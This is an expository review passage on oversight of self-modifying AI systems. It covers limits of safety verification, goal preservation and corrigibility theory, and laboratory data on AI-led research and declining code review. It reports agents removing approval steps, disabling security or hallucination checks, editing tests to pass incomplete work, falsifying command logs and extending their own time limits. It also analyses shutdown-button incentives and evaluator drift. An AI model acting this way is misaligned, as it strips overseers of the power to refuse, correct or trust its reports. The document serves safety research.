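Observing a violation proves that a system broke a prohibition, but a thousand steps without one don't prove that it never will. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. Pérez-Acle proves that for any correct rulebook n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook fails to approve. Confidentiality is even harder to verify, because two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped may only be slow. In general, no set of finite proofs can cover every program that leaks, and none can cover every program that doesn't.

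Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it meets a performance target. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to self-modification and argues that no algorithm can tell, from the fact that a system is certified safe today, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

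That conclusion doesn't rule out a useful admission rule, which has an easier job. Rice's theorem forbids a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It allows one that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects everything else. Such a procedure will turn down some good improvements, but it won't let a dangerous one through if its proofs and its definition of safety are sound. (Löb's theorem, a separate result, limits a system's ability to prove its own reasoning trustworthy.)

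### What a check can still prove

Limiting the time is one way to make the problem solvable. A checker can decide any rule about a program's first T steps by running the program for T steps. Zhang and colleagues rely on a similar limit in their construction. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly T steps on some programs, and its answer does not cover step T + 1.

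Such hard cases seem to be rare among ordinary programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle came from programs built to defeat the checker. This is only partly reassuring for a meta-evolver, because a search that keeps whatever passes a check doesn't sample programs at random.

Real computers are also finite, unlike the machines in Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that checking becomes possible in principle if developers restrict AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this works for one system at a time, but can't guarantee anything about every finite system that self-modification might produce. An outside check that examines each rewrite before it takes effect only has to handle one system at a time. But an exhaustive check is often impractical, because a program with only 300 bits of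 memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible memory states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Restricting the kinds of edits may work better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrates this with small programs made of logic gates. In the simplest case, one gate combines the first two of four inputs, another combines the last two, and a top gate combines the results. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). The repair agent may change the lower gates, but the harness keeps the top gate as AND.

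Suppose someone wants a program that outputs 1 when the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. It should output 1 on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0. But all three kinds of gate output 0 when both their inputs are 0, so the gate that reads the second pair outputs 0 whichever kind it is, and the AND gate at the top then outputs 0 too. No permitted edit can therefore produce the desired program, and people can establish this without predicting what the agent will try.

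The same experiment shows the separate effects of widening the agent's permissions (changing C) and improving its search (improving Σ). With eight inputs and seven gates, the agent could reach 81 different functions when it could edit only the four lowest gates, and 2,187 when it could edit all seven. With all seven editable, a search that learned from failed attempts reduced the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but it couldn't reach any additional functions.

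These are toy programs with exact tests, and a coding agent that can write arbitrary Python has no such simple limits. Developers can get closer to the toy case by letting a meta-evolver edit only a list of settings or a small special-purpose language. This rules out some possible improvements but lets developers guarantee things about all the edits that remain. But the list of permitted edits has to be stored where the system can't change it.

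### The reach of one edit

A rule change has wider effects than a change to a single skill because it affects which later changes survive. Lin and colleagues therefore call the meta-objective, the goal that directs the search over system designs, the "most leveraged control point". Changing one line in the scoring function can skew every later selection, whereas a faulty tool introduces one defect.

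Suppose a search has 100 rounds left and evaluates 10 candidates in each. A bad edit to one candidate affects that candidate and any descendants. If an edit removes a security test from the admission rule, all 1,000 later candidates skip the test. If 2% of them have a flaw that the test would have caught, about 20 flawed candidates become eligible, and later versions can build on any of them.

Lin and colleagues inferred this effect from how such systems work and didn't measure it. Good changes are also valuable because they affect every candidate, so a stricter security test would protect all 1,000.

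An ordinary edit can have a similar reach if it adds a standing rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that a few poisoned training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules into its harness that turn off security checks. The agent then follows those rules even on tasks that were not poisoned.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. A log might label all three edits "self-improvement", which would hide the differences between them: the first changes the measure of success, the second expands what the system can modify, and the third removes a person's chance to refuse.

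### What overseers lose

If a system can rewrite its admission rule, overseers lose the power to refuse, because the system can change the rule and resubmit any proposal they reject. For this reason, Gong and colleagues argue that approval of a new evaluator or update procedure must rest with an authority that the update can't modify or replace. Otherwise the update might first change the approval process itself. An earlier approval isn't enough, because it covers only the version that people examined. Lin and colleagues point out that a system that keeps changing after certification may no longer be that version when someone relies on the certificate.

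When a system rewrites the limits on its reach, overseers lose containment. They may still notice a harmful action and stop it, but more damage can occur first. Wider reach can also let the system edit its other constraints. An agent that gains write access to the folder with the grading script can change how it is graded, even though nobody gave it permission. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that creating a capability never confer the authority to use it. An agent could then write a tool that makes payments, but would still need separate permission to spend money.

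A system that controls the record could deprive overseers of the evidence they need to notice a problem and trace its source, even without deleting anything. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites an investigation in which some agents made the recorded commands differ from those they had run.

An accurate record can also mislead if people compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a security check catches 95% of attacks, and reviewers accept a new version if its catch rate is at most two percentage points lower than its predecessor's. After ten two-point losses, the check catches only 75%, although every version passed review. Lin and colleagues call this gradual erosion and recommend auditing the whole line of descent. Such an audit requires a saved early version and a record that the system can't rewrite.

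Losing the saved versions also makes rollback impossible. Even with a complete archive, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* notes that rollback covers only the effects the recovery system was designed to reverse. It can restore a file but can't unsend an email. Gong and colleagues give the more serious example of a power-grid controller, where restoring the old version doesn't by itself stop a blackout that is already spreading. When rollback can't reverse an action's effects, the admission rule and the limits on reach have to work before the system acts.

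### Telling a better system from a more lenient evaluator

When the measurement rules change, overseers can no longer compare new scores with old ones. Suppose a system scores 60, and after both it and its evaluator change, it scores 72. The system may have improved, or the evaluator may have become more lenient. Gong and colleagues call changes in the standard of judgment "evaluator drift" and recommend rescoring saved versions of the system with different versions of the evaluator, under the same test conditions.

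| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 69 |
| New system | 63 | 72 |

Only 3 of the 12 points gained come from the new system, which scores 3 points higher than the old one under either evaluator. The other 9 come from the change of evaluator, since the old system also scores 9 points higher under the new evaluator. Without the two extra tests, people would see only the 12-point rise.

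The same comparison can track safety. Let r be the rate of unsafe actions, J* an evaluator that stays fixed, and E* a fixed set of test conditions. The change in measured risk from one version to the next is

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J*, E*) − r(Sₜ; J*, E*)

A positive value means the new version took unsafe actions more often on the same tests. Because a fixed evaluator can become outdated, Gong and colleagues also suggest keeping the old tests when adding new ones, and running both on some of the same versions. A newly discovered failure may already have been present in earlier versions, so people should check those before attributing it to the latest update.

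Well-meant changes to the rules also cause trouble. Shah and Kathrotia point out that stricter safety rules make the scores in an archive out of date. An unsafe agent that scored high under the old rules can keep producing descendants until someone retests it.

Repeating the evaluator's judgments reduces only random errors. Lu shows that if each judgment is right at least two-thirds of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a majority of N judgments is wrong is at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 judgments. But a language model that consistently misses a certain flaw will miss it in all 101, and a second model trained on similar data may miss it too. Lu adds that the data used to choose a new version cannot also show that the judge was reliable. To check that, people need separate cases with answers they trust.

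*Infinity Machine* includes a simpler safeguard. If a self-modification produces a gain above a set threshold, the system holds it for review instead of activating it. This could catch an evaluator that became 9 points more lenient in one round, but probably not one that became 1 point more lenient in each of nine rounds.

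## Whether a self-modifying agent would preserve its constraints

A system that can edit a constraint might still have a reason to keep it. Before anyone built a meta-evolver from language models, researchers had studied a closely related question: whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its goals.

Most researchers who have studied this question gave the agent a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. According to their work, such an agent has good reasons to protect its utility function but hardly any reason to protect rules outside it.

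### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that begins with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, what the designers know about the environment, the machine's own initial code, and its utility function u. It generates possible rewrites and, for each one, tries to prove that

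u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current code)

When the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The only parts it cannot change are those reserved by the hardware, such as the clock.

The inequality is harder to satisfy than it looks because keeping the current code means continuing the search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of better rewrites the machine might find later. If the axioms are consistent, an accepted rewrite is therefore better than waiting for another one. The proof must also account for the later changes the new code would make.

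The machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove. Some have no proof, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that would take too long to find.

Schmidhuber's machine can change even its utility function, u, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Other rules have no such protection. Suppose the initial code runs a security check before every action, while u counts only finished tasks and the time they take. If the machine can prove that deleting the check saves time and has no other effect on u, it deletes the check. If u also subtracted points for each security breach, the machine would first have to prove that the time saved outweighed the expected penalty for breaches.

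A relaxed version of the design replaces > with ≥, so the machine makes any change that provably does not lower u. That machine could remove the check even if the check took no time to run, as long as u did not depend on security.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals, among other tendencies, unless their designers counteract them. A chess-playing robot illustrates this in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If someone changes the robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers, it will play less chess. The robot judges the change by its current goals, so it resists.

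Omohundro listed three exceptions in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent might have an odd utility function that rewards it for storing a different one. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save space, if it expected never to need that part. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers. An agent might also accept new goals if the alternative was worse, such as being destroyed. In all of these cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its existing ones.

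The reasoning that leads an agent to protect its goals can also lead it to change anything else about itself that gets in the way, including its constraints. Omohundro predicted that a capable system would treat barriers to self-modification as "problems to solve". If designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it could still build a second program to do the work, or run new code in a layer on top of the old.

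The argument is informal, and it assumes an agent that predicts the effects of its actions and judges them by stable goals.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its own future. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or the policy that the agent will use next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent values a plan at

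E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

where hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent discounts later utility.

The formula doesn't specify whether the agent judges future events by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It also doesn't specify whether the agent predicts its future actions from its current policy or from the policy it will have switched to. Everitt and colleagues studied three combinations of these choices, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

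Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score. To see how the three agents differ, suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1 point, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. It would win six games if it kept its present goal, but only one if it no longer cared about winning.

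| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it uses to predict its future moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse a change to its goal. The hedonistic agent replaces its goal with one that gives it a perfect score, and in the worst case its only remaining aim is to survive so that it keeps getting that score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it doesn't foresee the effect on how it plays, so it may damage itself by accident.

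Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies that perform equally well by its original utility function. The proof doesn't rule out tampering with things outside that function. A chess-playing agent, for example, might still alter its chess program to report wins that never happened, because that changes the information it receives but not its goal.

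Realistic agents may also remove useful parts of themselves. Designers often make a learning agent occasionally try actions that seem inferior, so that it can correct mistaken beliefs about the world. These experiments lower the agent's expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them. Because the rule requiring the experiments isn't part of the utility function, the agent could drop it without changing its goal, and it could drop a safety constraint in the same way.

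### How small errors can grow

The proof about realistic agents assumes perfect reasoning. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that make small mistakes. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so with discounting it can never expect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it can rewrite itself, the most it may stand to lose by step t is

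min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At the start, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An agent that tolerates an error of ε today can therefore choose a successor that will lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹ when step t arrives.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10. The worst-case loss is about 0.03 after 10 steps, 1.9 after 50, and the full 10 after 66. Heavier discounting makes the worst-case loss grow faster. With γ = 0.5, the agent can earn at most 2 and could lose all of it after 8 steps.

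Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount rates. These agents keep choosing what looks best by their own nearly correct standards, so they avoid changes that look worse. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the loss never exceeds 0.2, however often the agent rewrites itself.

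These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every agent would decline this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on goal preservation, because even an agent whose goals include a safety rule could lose that rule through a series of choices that each looked almost optimal at the time.

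The short trials that many meta-evolvers use are loosely similar, since ignoring everything after a trial is an extreme form of discounting. But the theorem doesn't apply directly, because a meta-evolver may not be maximizing expected utility.

### The difficulty of trusting a successor

An agent could try to avoid such mistakes by demanding a proof that each successor is safe. This leads to a different problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

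Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check every future action in advance, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
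3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step, that an action is safe if T proves it is safe. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P. Let P be the statement that a certain action is safe. If T could prove the second step for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. As LessWrong's *tiling agents* page explains, the agent couldn't trust its successor as it needs to, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

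The agent can sometimes trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system may be able to prove a weaker one sound. But that successor could trust only a system with still weaker axioms. This is a problem for a system that expects to rewrite itself thousands of times, because it would lose some of its reasoning power with each rewrite.

The Gödel machine seems to face this difficulty when a rewrite replaces its proof searcher, because it then has to rely on rewrites that the new searcher will approve later. It can avoid the problem if the change is simple enough to predict in full, such as replacing a subroutine with one that gives the same answers in half the time.

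*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013. It also sketches results in which agents that maximize expected utility preserve their properties. The obstacle therefore limits one kind of guarantee but doesn't prevent self-improvement. Current meta-evolvers accept changes based on test scores, so they avoid the obstacle but also lack the guarantee.

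### Goals and outer constraints

Even a perfect solution to goal preservation would protect only what is in the utility function. A realistic agent that can edit an outer constraint C compares two quantities:

E[U | keep C] and E[U | remove C]

where U is its utility function. If the second is larger, the agent has a reason to remove C. Its goals are the same before and after, so people who checked only the goals would find nothing wrong.

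Suppose an agent repairs software and values only the number of repairs it completes. It expects to complete 80 if a person has to approve each one, and 100 if no approval is required. Based on those numbers alone, it should remove the approval step.

The threat of being shut down could lead the agent to keep the step. Let p be the probability that people notice the removal, and suppose they would then shut the agent down before it completed any repairs. Removing the step would yield an expected 100(1 − p) repairs, so the agent keeps it if p is above 0.2. But this protects the constraint only while oversight is working. If the agent can also edit its logs, it may be able to lower p below 0.2 before removing the step.

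Designers could instead make the constraint part of the utility function. Everitt and colleagues consider a simple version, in which the function penalizes every self-modification. This penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code, and they think it may be hard to write a function that allows only good changes. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar objection to penalties for deception. An agent that still gained from misleading people would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover.

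A constraint in the utility function also becomes harder for people to change. Suppose the agent values having repairs approved by a particular security team, and the company later gives that job to another team. The agent judges the new arrangement by its present utility function, which gives no value to the new team's approval, so a realistic agent would resist the update. People can revise a constraint that is outside the utility function, but the agent has no built-in reason to keep it.

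### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from outside. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or switch it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair any safety measure that breaks, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

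"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the agent's normal task, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down after the programmers press the button.

A shutdown button that simply switches the agent from its normal scoring function to one that rewards shutting down doesn't work. If the agent expects 100 points from its normal task and 50 from shutting down, it gains by preventing people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

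Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which adds an adjustment to make the two outcomes equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if someone does, where

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

The agent calculates f separately for each possible first action. It will shut down if someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up anything to keep the button working.

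Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, which loses the agent one point, or let them keep running. The numbers below are invented.

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task, U_N | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown before adjustment, U_S | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment, f | 99 | 1,100 |
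| Shutdown after adjustment | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers machines that ignore the button, because the adjustment cancels the 1,000-point penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that it has this preference however small the saving and however large the penalty. The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so it would give up its shutdown behaviour to avoid the slightest inconvenience.

Utility indifference can also distort the agent's other choices. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5. The agent evaluates its options as if nobody will press the shutdown button. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, that assumption rules out tails, and the agent expects 10. It therefore has a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad luck.

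Armstrong's own version preserves shutdown behaviour, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements. They also saw a conflict between requiring the agent to pursue its normal task until someone presses the button and requiring it to keep the button working. Keeping the button working takes time and effort, and it isn't clear how much the agent should devote to it. An agent that put preserving the button above everything else might use up all its resources checking it repeatedly.

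### Whether the theory applies to a meta-evolver

These results describe agents that predict the future and evaluate it against a goal. Many meta-evolvers may do neither. MetaDE, which tunes the settings of another search, does not model its own future and has no incentive to protect its current objective. If people replace its evaluator halfway through a run, it will start searching for higher scores on the new one.

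One reply to the worry about self-modifying agents is that it doesn't apply to blind search. Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction in their model, where standard learning algorithms don't count as self-modifying because a single fixed rule governs how their behaviour changes with experience. By that standard, a meta-evolver with a frozen top level might not be self-modifying either.

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm is much closer to today's systems. It lets a learner modify itself, periodically checks whether reward has been arriving faster since each change, and undoes the changes that didn't help. It doesn't need to prove or predict what a change will do.

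Blind search is easier to correct than a realistic agent, but its constraints still aren't safe. Of the three agents, it most resembles the ignorant one, which may damage itself because it doesn't foresee the effects of a change. Blind search can likewise lose a constraint by accident, and selection adds pressure to loosen any constraint that lowers the score.

The failure of utility indifference also has a counterpart in blind search. If nobody uses the stop button during the trials, a version with a broken button scores as well as one with a working button, and a version that saves a little time by no longer checking the button scores slightly better. The search will tend to keep the faster version, since being able to stop doesn't raise the score.

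The opposite reply is that many meta-evolvers don't make changes blindly. In Zhou's system and in AEvo, a language model decides what to change, and it may foresee that a security check will lower the score. If it pursues the score it was told to raise, Omohundro's point about barriers applies, even if the goal lasts for only one session. *The AI Scientist*'s attempts to extend its own time limit fit this description, though they don't show that the model had any goal beyond finishing its task.

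Whether an agent would protect its goals is a separate question. In the hyperagent experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed, so no edit to the search could change whatever goals they contained. The model had little to protect except the instructions in its prompts. If a meta-evolver could train the model or choose which model ran the next round, a model with lasting goals would have a reason to prefer successors that shared them and to resist people who wanted a different successor.

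The older theory applies to a meta-evolver to the extent that the component proposing changes is capable and goal-directed. Soares and colleagues say that corrigibility problems arise only when an agent is intelligent and independent enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code. People can't tell whether the theory applies by looking at the search procedure alone, because the same procedure could use random edits or edits proposed by a very capable model.

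Experiments could help tell the cases apart. If edits are random and a limit can move equally far in either direction, about half of the proposed changes should loosen it, before any selection. A goal-directed proposer should suggest loosening more often, especially after it learns that the limit is lowering the score. This is still weak evidence of a lasting goal, because the model might only be imitating engineers, who also relax limits that block their work. Stronger evidence would be a model that could choose its successor and repeatedly rejected higher-scoring candidates in favour of ones that shared its aims.

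## Oversight when AI systems do AI development

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the research institute RAND by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, reports that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding, from October 2026, covers only what organizations have made public. Sarma and colleagues add that neither AI laboratories nor the leading hardware vendors systematically report how much of their research AI does, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

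Models already write much of the software that laboratories use to build later models. A laboratory is therefore a kind of improvement loop, in which the current model proposes many of the changes while people control the strategy, the evaluator and the outer constraints. The concern about meta-evolvers applies to the extent that this division breaks down. If it did, research agents could do a lot of damage. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

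### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

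The share of code written by AI doesn't show who decided what to build or how much faster the work went. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated an engineering speed-up of about 1.6 times at Anthropic and OpenAI.

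Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who does the work. Its scale, from the research organization Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" such work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

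Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that the definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it, which leaves a further gap in oversight.

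OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures the work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers the agents could replace.

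An intern in this sense still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates that the share of tasks agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the overall rise may also reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

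Apart from the estimate of a 1.6-times speed-up, all of these figures come from the companies themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. The November news report *KI macht sich selber besser*, from stol.it, gives the main results. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on performance tests since October 2025 as before. AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, although METR called that number uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make substantial, fully autonomous contributions to the most important phases of training.

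These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it. METR had made a similar point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, objecting that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Oversight could therefore come under strain long before any work reaches AL5.

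### Writing code, proposing rules and changing rules

A model can take part in AI development in three ways that affect oversight differently. It can write code to a human specification, propose changes to tests or monitors for people to approve, or change tests or monitors without approval.

The laboratories' figures document the first of these thoroughly. If an engineer asks for a faster data loader and Claude writes one, the model has changed neither the strategy nor the outer constraints. The code may still contain mistakes, and some could affect how a later model turns out. But people can look for them with tests they chose.

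Models very likely propose changes to tests and monitors too, since these are code and models write most of the code. The published figures don't show how often, because an 80% share of all merged lines could include most of the lines in a monitoring system or hardly any. OpenAI's November report offers some evidence about where the ideas come from. According to Infobae, the researchers in it who worked on safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to a person. To find a documented case of this kind of approval, we have to look at a research system, the Infinity Machine, which requires it for new evaluators except in autonomous mode.

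Some research systems have also changed their own checks without approval. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators without a person approving each one, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled its hallucination check. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports giving models permission to change the tests or monitors that govern them. Anthropic's finding of no AL5 work is consistent with this but not conclusive, because the index rates whole tasks. A person could approve the result of an AL4 task without noticing that one of its edits had weakened a test.

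A laboratory could move from approved to unapproved changes without deciding to. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, who described stages of AI adoption. He placed Anthropic at the third stage, where development is automated and people step in only for exceptions. Unless every edit to a test counts as an exception, some edits will take effect without anyone looking at them.

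People can also give a required approval without properly checking what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another had produced. These individual remarks can't show how common the practice is, but people who work this way would find it hard to notice a deleted check.

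### Whether change can outrun review

Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that systems able to modify themselves in open-ended ways could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them. In their experiments, a new version joined the archive as soon as it ran, so the search never had to wait for a reviewer.

If a laboratory requires a person to approve every change, and that person actually reads each one, faster coding lengthens the queue but produces no unreviewed changes. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, which is what we would expect if the requirement were still holding. Change outruns review only when an organization responds to the queue by reviewing changes less carefully. The premise that change outruns review therefore depends on what organizations do under pressure, as well as on how fast machines work.

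The best evidence on this comes from outside the AI laboratories. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The first row of the table covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

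| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of that rise, since the researchers' more cautious estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

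The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also rose. At the start of the study, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, roughly nine times as many. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically.

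The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The merge rate declined slightly, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would probably have had to undo more code if lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product.

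Merge and revert rates are weak evidence that the remaining review was good. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. Some problems, such as an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to maintain, may not show up for years. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests had grown by a factor of 1.8.

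A low revert rate could be misleading for changes to outer constraints. Customers complain when an edit breaks a payment page, but a weakened monitor raises fewer alarms, and a test that checks less produces fewer failures. Both changes look like improvements, so nobody has a reason to undo them.

The company was also unusual in that it had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, and it wasn't building frontier models. Open-source AI projects are a second source of evidence. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organizations and found that about 80% of those with no detected AI use still had a human review, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, though that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that use automation to submit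 huge numbers of pull requests, the review rate fell below 30%.

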